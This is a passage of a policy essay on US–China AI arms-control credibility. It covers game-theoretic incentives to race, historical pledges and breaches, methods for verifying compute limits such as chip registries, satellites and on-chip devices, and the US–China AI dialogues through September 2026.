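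*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, is more sceptical. It argues that a country with human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at an acceptable cost, and might fail. In some of RAND's simulations, ideas spread and the follower caught up. In others, even a modest lead could become overwhelming without any AI improving itself, because the leader earned more, invested more and learned more from its users.

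Much of the argument depends on what each side is assumed to gain from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable and allows some benefits to spill over to the loser. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, partly because it raises many other risks.

The evidence so far suggests that a lead of a few months doesn't last. Chinese labs have stayed within about half a year of American ones while using a seventh of the compute, partly by learning from them. A country that secretly broke a limit on today's models would probably gain only a temporary advantage, and its rival could still respond. That record is much weaker evidence about AI that does most of the research on its successors, because the leader might then pull away faster than its ideas could spread. A promise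 to limit ordinary models is therefore easier to sustain than a promise to avoid self-improving AI, though the second matters most to people worried about losing control of AI.

A government that thinks the winner will take everything will treat the contest as one that can end, whether or not it can. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make itself able to "ride out" a rival's breakthrough by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons. That would lower the rival's payoff from defecting (T), and it would work even if the rival never promised anything.

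### Who can bind the United States?

An American president can abandon an agreement as quickly as a predecessor signed it. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His own term ends in January 2029, so in a little over two years a successor could abandon any promise he made now.

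A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, which is hard to get in a divided Senate. In 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. Presidents often avoid the vote. Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, and Trump left it in 2018.

Even Senate approval of a treaty only weakly binds a later president. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2019 Trump withdrew from the one banning intermediate-range missiles. The Senate had approved both treaties, but neither president asked for its consent before withdrawing. A law could add some protection, but as Powell notes, one Congress cannot bind another.

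Ratification is still informative, because a president who can get 67 Senate votes has shown that much of the opposing party accepts the agreement, which makes it more likely to survive an election. An agreement based on one president's friendship with Xi provides no evidence of that support.

The US government can promise what its own agencies will do, but private companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train the leading models. It is unclear which existing law would let a president order a company to halt a training run for years, and any company that lost money would probably sue. An American promise would be much more believable if Congress first gave the government the power to enforce it on companies.

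### Who can bind China?

China's leaders don't face elections, and in 2018 the country removed the limit on presidential terms, so Xi could plausibly still be in office in 2030 to keep a promise he makes now. He also has more power over companies than a US president does, and no Chinese lab could expect to defeat the party in court. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market launch, which would have been the world's largest, two days before it was due.

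It is harder to tell who decides and whether others obey. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, so American officials struggle to work out whom to negotiate with. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier talks, said China's "scripted" diplomacy does not suit a new and changing subject like AI. Someone senior has presumably approved the script, which is an advantage, but it doesn't help when the Americans propose something it doesn't cover.

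Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Chinese Communist Party might be ready to set up a "leading group" on AI. The party uses these groups, which Xi often chairs, to centralise decisions that involve several agencies. One on AI would give Washington a clearer counterpart, but it would not show outsiders whether the armed forces and intelligence services were following its orders.

Secrecy makes a Chinese promise hard to judge even if it is sincere. An American president who abandons an agreement usually announces it, and if he breaks one quietly, journalists, members of Congress or disgruntled officials may find out. China has fewer people who could safely expose a breach. Xi could keep a promise for ten years and get little credit, because Americans would still wonder whether they had missed a breach.

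### The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber-theft

The closest precedent for a promise about invisible, software-based activity dates from 25 September 2015, when Xi agreed with Obama at the White House that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its companies. The pledge did not cover spying for military or political purposes. It would not have forbidden the recent theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office by hackers whom American officials linked to China.

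Obama had pressured Beijing first. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and those who profited from their work. At the end of August The Washington Post reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for urgent talks two weeks before the summit. The two governments also agreed that senior officials would meet regularly on cybercrime.

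The early evidence was mixed. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said it had blocked an intrusion by China-linked hackers the day after the announcement, and others over the next three weeks. But in June 2016 another security company, FireEye, reported that the number of network break-ins it had counted by Chinese groups fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

American officials gave the pledge some of the credit for the decline, and the threat of sanctions may well have helped. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge is unlikely to have started it. The charges against the five officers came at about the right time to have done so, as did changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, including the use of state hackers for private profit.

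The numbers also covered only the break-ins that FireEye found. Chinese hackers may have become more selective and better at hiding, and much of the work appears to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled. FireEye saw a decline in 25 other countries too. A domestic reorganisation or better concealment explains this wider decline more easily than a bargain with Washington does, although China made similar pledges to Britain and the G20 later in 2015.

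Several causes probably reduced the crude, large-scale theft, and the pledge probably helped keep it down for a while. Xi gave up little by promising to limit theft that he was already bringing under control. That made the promise easier to keep, but it also means we can infer little from the episode about whether he would give up something he valued.

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative's office said that Chinese state-backed hacking of American companies had continued. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security. The charges said their group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, starting in about 2014, which would mean that some of the theft never stopped.

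China denied breaking the pledge and accused the United States of inventing the charges. It also pointed to American spying. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, indicated that the National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The United States answered that it spied for national security and did not pass secrets to American companies. That distinction means less in China, where the state owns many of the largest firms.

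More than three years passed between the pledge and the December 2018 charges, or 13 three-month periods in the repeated game. The charges were a weak punishment, because the accused men were in China and were never likely to stand trial. The tariffs that the United States began imposing in July 2018 hurt more. They rested partly on the trade office's findings about hacking, but also on wider complaints about how China obtained American technology, so Beijing could not expect to escape them just by stopping the hacking. The stakes in commercial hacking were modest, and no single theft could settle the rivalry. A promise about advanced AI would carry a higher T, and violations would need a faster response than the hacking got.

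### Each side's list of broken promises

China has also accused the United States of going back on its word. In June 2019 its State Council published a white paper that said Washington had "backtracked" three times in trade talks. In March 2018, according to the paper, Washington announced tariffs only weeks after receiving Chinese negotiators. That May the two sides agreed not to fight a trade war, but ten days later the White House said it would go ahead with tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods. In May 2019 the United States raised tariffs on another $200 billion of goods. American officials said they did so because China itself had backtracked by deleting agreed commitments from the draft agreement.

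The pattern returned in 2025. Three weeks after a trade truce in Geneva, China's commerce ministry complained that Washington had undermined the truce with new guidance on AI chips, a halt to sales of chip design software and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas. Trump had said days earlier that China had "totally violated" the truce, mainly because rare earths were not arriving as he expected.

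China's oldest complaint concerns Taiwan. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to the island, but ten years later it agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter jets. Washington says the commitment always depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement. Chinese officials also cite the agreements that Trump has left, including the Iran deal and, twice, the Paris climate accord.

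Americans also point to assurances they say China did not keep. At the same appearance in September 2015, Xi said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. China later put missiles there, which it calls defensive. In a trade deal signed in January 2020, China promised to buy far more American goods and services, but it bought only 58 percent of the promised total, according to the economist Chad Bown. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall.

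The American reversals on this list were mostly public, and many were legal. Several of the Chinese ones involve conduct that Beijing denies or describes differently. Both kinds suggest to a government deciding whether to restrain its AI that the other side's promises may not last, but an open withdrawal does less damage than a hidden breach. The missile treaties that Bush and Trump left each required six months' notice, which gave the other side time to prepare, but six months is about as long as the entire American lead in AI.

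## Could each side check on the other without exposing its own secrets?

Rivals have almost never agreed to let each other's inspectors go anywhere at any time. If the United States and China did, each could see the other cheating as it happened and would need little trust.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating alone can't explain why arms control is rare, because a state can always prove it isn't arming by letting inspectors in. It hesitates because of the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that the inspecting side can exploit.

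### Enough inspection, but not too much

In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it, though the main results also hold if both can arm. An agreement can work only if the watching state is likely enough to catch a violation that cheating isn't worthwhile. The watching state must also not learn so much that it would rather drop the agreement and use what it has learned in a war or an arms race.

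A simplified version can use the payoffs from the earlier breakout example, with C = 10, T = 14 and R = 4. Let q be the chance that inspection catches a cheater in time. As before, cheating doesn't pay if q is at least 0.4. Now suppose that inspection also teaches the inspecting side secrets that would be worth gq to it in a race. If it drops the agreement and races, it gets R + gq, so it will stay only if C ≥ R + gq, or

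q ≤ (C − R)/g.

If g is 10, q can be as high as 0.6, and any inspection that catches between 40 and 60 percent of cheaters passes both tests. If g is 20, q can't exceed 0.3, which is below the 40 percent minimum, so no level of inspection passes both. The agreement then fails even though both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing beyond whether a state was complying, no matter how tempting the weapon. A state that learned of cheating immediately would be no worse off than if it had never signed. That would hold even for a breakout in AI, so the question is how much else an inspector would learn.

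### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing UN inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so to protect Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The Iraqi office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

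The naval treaty of 1922 needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could have told which it was making. The minister in charge of Britain's navy worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", and Britain opposed them partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had.

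In the 1980s the United States wanted to inspect Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", until it realised that it couldn't give Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

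The three arms races in the study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is clearly common. It is harder to know how often the trade-off decided the outcome, since officials who dislike an agreement can use secrecy as an excuse. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their generals had resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence.

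### What an AI inspector would learn

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines two features of technologies that have both civilian and military uses. The harder it is for an outsider to tell those uses apart, the more closely inspectors must look. The more deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy, the more they will see beyond what they came to check.

Two features of AI make it hard for each side to check on the other. Defenders and attackers can use the same model, and a data centre looks the same from outside whichever of them it serves. Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile, but when a lab deletes a model, they can't be sure that nobody kept a copy on a few hard drives.

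Unlike counting missiles, inspecting an AI model could hand it to the other side, because an inspector who copies the model's weights has the model. Checking how a lab trained a model could also reveal the methods that keep that lab ahead. The risk is greater for American labs, since most of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

China would risk more in other ways. Much more is already public about the United States, including the locations of many of its data centres. A full count of China's chips would show Washington how many had been smuggled in and who had bought them, and Washington could use that information to tighten export controls. Beijing might reasonably fear that a chip inventory would also help Washington choose targets for sanctions.

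Chips are much easier to inspect than AI models. They are physical objects made in a few factories, and most sit in commercial buildings that hold few military secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends keeping AI data centres away from military sites so that inspectors see less military activity. AI is probably harder to inspect without exposing secrets than battleships but easier than cyber weapons. It is closer to battleships if the agreement limits chips, and closer to cyber weapons if it limits what software may do.

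### How long could a verified pause last?

Besides exposing secrets, verification costs money. The 19-month limit in Gan's example of an AI pause comes from weighing that cost against the agreement's value to each country.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, the monthly rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret breach. If the follower refuses, both race and get R. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance and then decides whether to pause or to restart in secret. The victim of a breach has w months to find out and respond. If it finds out in time, it restarts too and both get R. Otherwise the cheater gets T.

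A cheater's chance of getting caught in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

Halving the time to respond doubles the monitoring needed. But neither country will accept a monitoring burden greater than C − R, which is what it gains by agreeing instead of racing. Beyond that point, it would do better to refuse the agreement and race.

In Gan's example, C is 2.5, T is 3.2 and R is 1, so each country will pay up to 1.5 (C minus R) for monitoring. But monitoring that would find one breach a month costs each country 27. As growing compute shortens the time the follower needs to catch up, deterring the follower costs more.

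| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at about month 19. The agreement lasts only 11 months if the victim needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breach, or if compute doubles every three months rather than every six. If both countries do the same safety research during the pause, and can verify that too, the pause becomes more valuable and lasts about 25 months.

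The pause is harder to verify when the two countries are closer to equal. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's prices the agreement could never start. So an equal cap on compute, which would suit China better than a freeze, would require much better monitoring.

Greater danger doesn't always help an agreement hold either. In a version where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, if one side breaks the agreement, the other would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart therefore isn't believable, and monitoring can't deter a breach. Six months of safety research make the threat believable, but the agreement lasts only until about month 10.

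Gan chose the payoffs and prices for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more robust, though it depends on compute continuing to grow. If the two countries also stopped installing new chips, a secret project would take as long to catch up in the second year as in the first.

The price of 27 covers only the resources that monitoring uses, and Gan leaves lost secrets out of the game. The agreement can start only if the price is at most 47, so it fails from the beginning if the secrets that monitoring exposes add more than about 20 to each country's price. Even that limit is optimistic, because secrets that one country loses may help the other to race.

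### Methods of checking

The table lists the main proposals, with Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of how long each would take to develop. They give no estimate for the trusted site and say only that work on it must start early.

| Method | What it can detect | What it may give away | Development needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | Large data centres, secret projects | Little that rivals don't already seek | Under 1 year |
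| Chip registries and counts | Missing chips | The size and location of a country's compute | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Chips that someone adds, removes or rewires | Layouts, staff and perhaps code | Up to 2 years |
| Re-running declared work at a trusted site | False accounts of what chips did | Code and weights, if security fails | Probably years |
| Secure devices beside chips | Forbidden uses | Anything the device can read | 2–3 years |
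| Features built into chips | Location, forbidden uses | The same, and possibly control of the chip | 2–5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation | Whatever the staff know | Under 1 year |

### Finding the chips

Satellites are the least intrusive method because they need no permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well satellites would detect data centres of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. In one test, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

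Whether that is good enough depends on what an agreement forbids. Several proposals would ban training runs above a ceiling of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ calculations, depending on the proposal. The last two columns below are based on the assumption that each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed.

| H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
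|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's | 4 weeks | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very large site, hard to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |

To break the highest compute ceiling within a year, a country would have to hide a site with about 80,000 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets the lowest ceiling, which a country could break with chips that fit in a shipping container. Checking compliance with it would therefore take much more than satellites. Better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, so a ceiling that is safe today may have to be lowered later.

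Electricity records are of limited use for finding data centres. A steady 10-megawatt load could be a data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant, and a foreign government would need the local power company's cooperation to see it. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Counting chips from the factory onwards avoids some of this guesswork. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory those chips need. Inspectors could record each new chip there and follow it to a registered data centre. They would then only have to find the chips made before the agreement began.

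Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the rest, but roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. A chip registry would also have to cover Chinese chip factories, which will matter more as Huawei and others expand. The main weakness is political, since Washington and Beijing would have to let each other track chips that each considers strategic.

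### Checking what the chips are doing

A complete inventory of chips would show only where they were. A country could declare a data centre, let inspectors in and still use the chips there for a forbidden training run.

One answer is to make the owner of the chips log everything they do. Inspectors pick random entries from the log, rerun the recorded work on other computers, and compare the results. If 5 percent of the entries are false and inspectors check 50, they have a 92 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. This could work without showing the inspectors any code, because the computers that rerun the work only need to report whether the results match.

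Those computers have to be somewhere both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The site would hold each country's code and perhaps its weights, so a single breach could reveal more than years of ordinary spying.

The log must also cover nearly all the computing time. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95 percent of their work. The other 5 percent is the work of 2,500 chips, which in a year could do about 30 times as much computing as the draft treaty allows for a single training run.

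Inspectors could instead measure how much electricity the chips use, which reveals little about the code. But training and ordinary use sometimes look the same, and a government willing to train 20 percent more slowly might be able to disguise its training as ordinary use.

A cruder method would physically prevent large training runs. Technicians would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and allow only slow connections between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing code. Scher and Thiergart consider this method one of the best options if governments need something soon. The slow connections would hinder legitimate work with images and video, however, and a new training method that needed less communication would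 defeat the restriction.

The most ambitious proposals put a small, secure computer beside each AI chip, or build its functions into the chip. Such a device could monitor the chip's activity and report only whether it was allowed, much as the missile sensor did in the 1980s. Tampering with the device might destroy the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that governments could eventually combine such devices with human sources into six largely independent layers of verification, any of which might catch a cheater on its own. They also found that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined country could probably get around the technical layers.

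International inspectors already use cameras to monitor nuclear sites around the clock. But an inspection agency for AI may not include both the United States and China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agency of American allies as more likely than one that includes China, partly because Western governments fear Chinese espionage. Allies could test inspection methods on each other, but they would learn nothing about what China was doing.

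### Asking the people who work there

A single engineer, whether interviewed by inspectors or acting as a whistleblower, might reveal a secret project that satellites had missed. Neither method needs new technology. An agreement could let inspectors question engineers in a neutral country and offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation.

If each person on a secret project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 people would have a 99 percent chance of exposure within the year. A project with 20 people would have only an 18 percent chance. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, which makes whistleblowing less likely to expose it.

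The arithmetic also assumes that people decide independently, but they may all fear the same police or believe that the other side is cheating too. An engineer who can describe a violation can usually also describe how the model works, so both governments would have reason to keep their best people away from foreign interviewers.

### Why China distrusts chips that report their location

China has already objected to one form of chip-based checking. On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 chip to China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks". Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator feared someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor.

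The Chinese regulator's notice about Nvidia's H20 chip, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, mentioned "serious security issues" but named no flaw in the chip. Instead, the regulator cited American politicians who wanted tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly said that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The complaint also suited Beijing's effort to get Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

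In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where their advanced chips are, to catch smugglers. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* identified this bill as the proposal behind the regulator's concern.

One way to check a chip's location is for servers in known places to send it a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. A smuggled chip in Shanghai could delay its answer to seem further away, but it couldn't answer a server in Kuala Lumpur fast enough to seem nearby. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret digital key and get a computer near the server to answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing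 chips could protect their keys from a determined government.

In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill was then one of three on chip security that the Senate might add to its annual defence bill. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

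Timing a chip's reply reveals only its rough location, not what it is computing. Beijing worries more that a chip that can follow one remote instruction may be able to follow others. Some verification proposals would give chips a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. An international regulator could withhold renewal to stop a forbidden training run, but anyone who took control of the licences could shut down a country's data centres. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects any kill switch and points out that the company's chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems.

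Washington is also unlikely to let a Chinese company design the device that monitors American AI. It has banned new telecoms equipment from Huawei over similar fears. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the designs and then scan finished chips to check that they match. Nobody can yet do this reliably for chips with billions of parts, which is one reason to start with a simpler device beside the chip.

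American tracking would also help enforce export controls that China never accepted. If Chinese officials first see location checks used this way, they may be slower to accept the same technology in an agreement that binds both sides.

### A ban without inspection

Governments sometimes agree to a ban without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

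The United States risked little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, because it had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 and relied on nuclear ones. The Soviet Union also signed, but then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that also did civilian research on medicines and vaccines.

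In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

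That record shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. Thousands of people took part in the violation for well over a decade before a senior insider exposed it. Some of them thought they were only keeping up with the United States. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had been sure the Americans had a secret programme too. Inspections could have corrected that mistake and exposed the Soviet violation.

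A large AI project would be easier to spot than a biological weapons programme because it needs many scarce chips and a great deal of power, while most of the equipment for making biological weapons also has legitimate uses in a vaccine factory. But a project to make an existing model better at hacking could be small enough to hide almost anywhere. Agreements on how governments use AI, such as the pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, have no inspections, and neither does the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

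Governments later spent more than six years negotiating to add inspections to the convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators said that inspections would do little to catch cheaters and could expose American work on defences against biological attack, as well as drug companies' trade secrets. AI companies would have even more reason to object, because a rival could run a stolen model the same day, without first having to build the factory it would need to use a stolen drug formula.

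## What have official and unofficial talks achieved?

Governments that refuse inspections can still talk, because each side reveals only what it chooses to say. For the same reason, talks may prove little. Fearon assumed that two states that both preferred mutual restraint could tell each other so, but the game theorist Robert Aumann had already found a flaw in this idea in 1990. In the starting case of the earlier trust table, a government that secretly plans to race gets 8 if its rival believes its promise and shows restraint, but only 4 if the rival races too. It will therefore promise restraint as readily as an honest government would, so the rival learns nothing from the promise.

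People don't always reason this way. The economist Gary Charness reported in 2000 that players in similar games cooperated much more often when one of them could announce a move in advance. Talk is also more believable when the speaker has no reason to deceive. For instance, neither government gains by misleading the other about how terrorists misuse chatbots. So talks should help with shared dangers and misunderstandings, but they probably won't convince either side that the other would hold back.

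### From Woodside to Lima

In early November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain. On 15 November, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Geneva meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules. The two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and serious risks, and that the world needs some way to govern it. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". In their own summaries, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology.

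The talks stalled because the Americans wanted technical detail and the Chinese wanted a broader discussion. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American team, while the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese one. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) partly blame this mismatch between the delegations and recommend that each country send both senior officials and technical experts.

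Even with better delegates, the two governments would have wanted different things from the talks. In a technical discussion, the Americans would have learned how China tests its models, but Beijing wanted fewer restrictions and would not have gotten them. A broad discussion would have put those restrictions on the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal suits Washington better than Beijing, because it would limit the talks to exchanging technical practices, with nothing to negotiate, and would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

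The two governments did better at the United Nations in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI skills. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. This let both sides get the text they wanted, which is one way around the mutual-constraint dilemma. But agreement was easy because the resolutions are not binding and leave out military uses, and neither government would agree as readily to limit its own compute.

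At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", without saying what that would involve. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. One obstacle was that talks with Washington about AI and nuclear weapons would distance Beijing from Moscow. China had also suspended its nuclear arms-control talks with the United States that July, in protest at arms sales to Taiwan.

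If the negotiation took that long, it began around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier, so the Geneva talks were at most one stage in it. The Lima agreement shows that the two governments could agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons while their relations were poor. It is weaker evidence that a regular AI dialogue leads to such agreements, because the dialogue had met only once by then.

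### A dialogue revived through trade talks

The two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI, according to *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), but they arranged no talks. The next official discussion came 28 months after Geneva.

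By May 2026, American officials had a new reason to try talks again, because American models had just found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. The Carnegie Endowment, writing before the Beijing summit, expected Chinese models to catch up soon. It thought scepticism about such talks was appropriate but backed another attempt. Fudan University noted that, as the two governments prepared, the Americans spoke openly about wanting a formal channel, while China's foreign ministry would say only that the two sides were discussing arrangements for Trump's visit.

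Bessent was the first to speak publicly about the plan, telling CNBC that the talks would seek "best practices" for keeping AI models away from non-state groups, according to Semafor. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. But the White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and poultry and doesn't mention AI.

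Sceptics on both sides distrusted the other's motives. Some Americans told Semafor that a dialogue could backfire. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. If asking for talks looks like weakness, each government has a reason to wait for the other to ask. This may help explain why it took four months to arrange a meeting.

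On 4 September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned talks as the first of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. But when Bessent met He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, they discussed AI alongside trade. The text of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which only repeats the headline.

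Chinese state radio called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade-consultation mechanism. The arrangement partly meets the American complaint that Chinese delegates lacked authority, because Vice-Premier He Lifeng, a Politburo member, is far senior to the official who led the Chinese team in Geneva. But He and Bessent are economic policymakers, and both had tariffs to settle at the same meeting. In trade talks, the same negotiators also handle chips and AI safety, so they can more easily exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, but it is harder to keep the two issues separate.

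### The September texts line by line

Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. In the table, the American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's Chinese-language list of outcomes and its English version, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

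| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | They agreed to set up a "communication channel for SI incidents" | They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Not mentioned; the text uses "artificial intelligence" |

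The two texts nearly match on substance, which is an improvement on May. Neither names the officials or agencies that will take part, defines an incident, or mentions military AI or any limit on what either country may build. AI comes seventh in China's list of eight outcomes.

Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, called the Chinese statement "light on details". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI-controlled drone hit a ship, that memorandum might do more to prevent a wrong response than a general discussion of risks and benefits.

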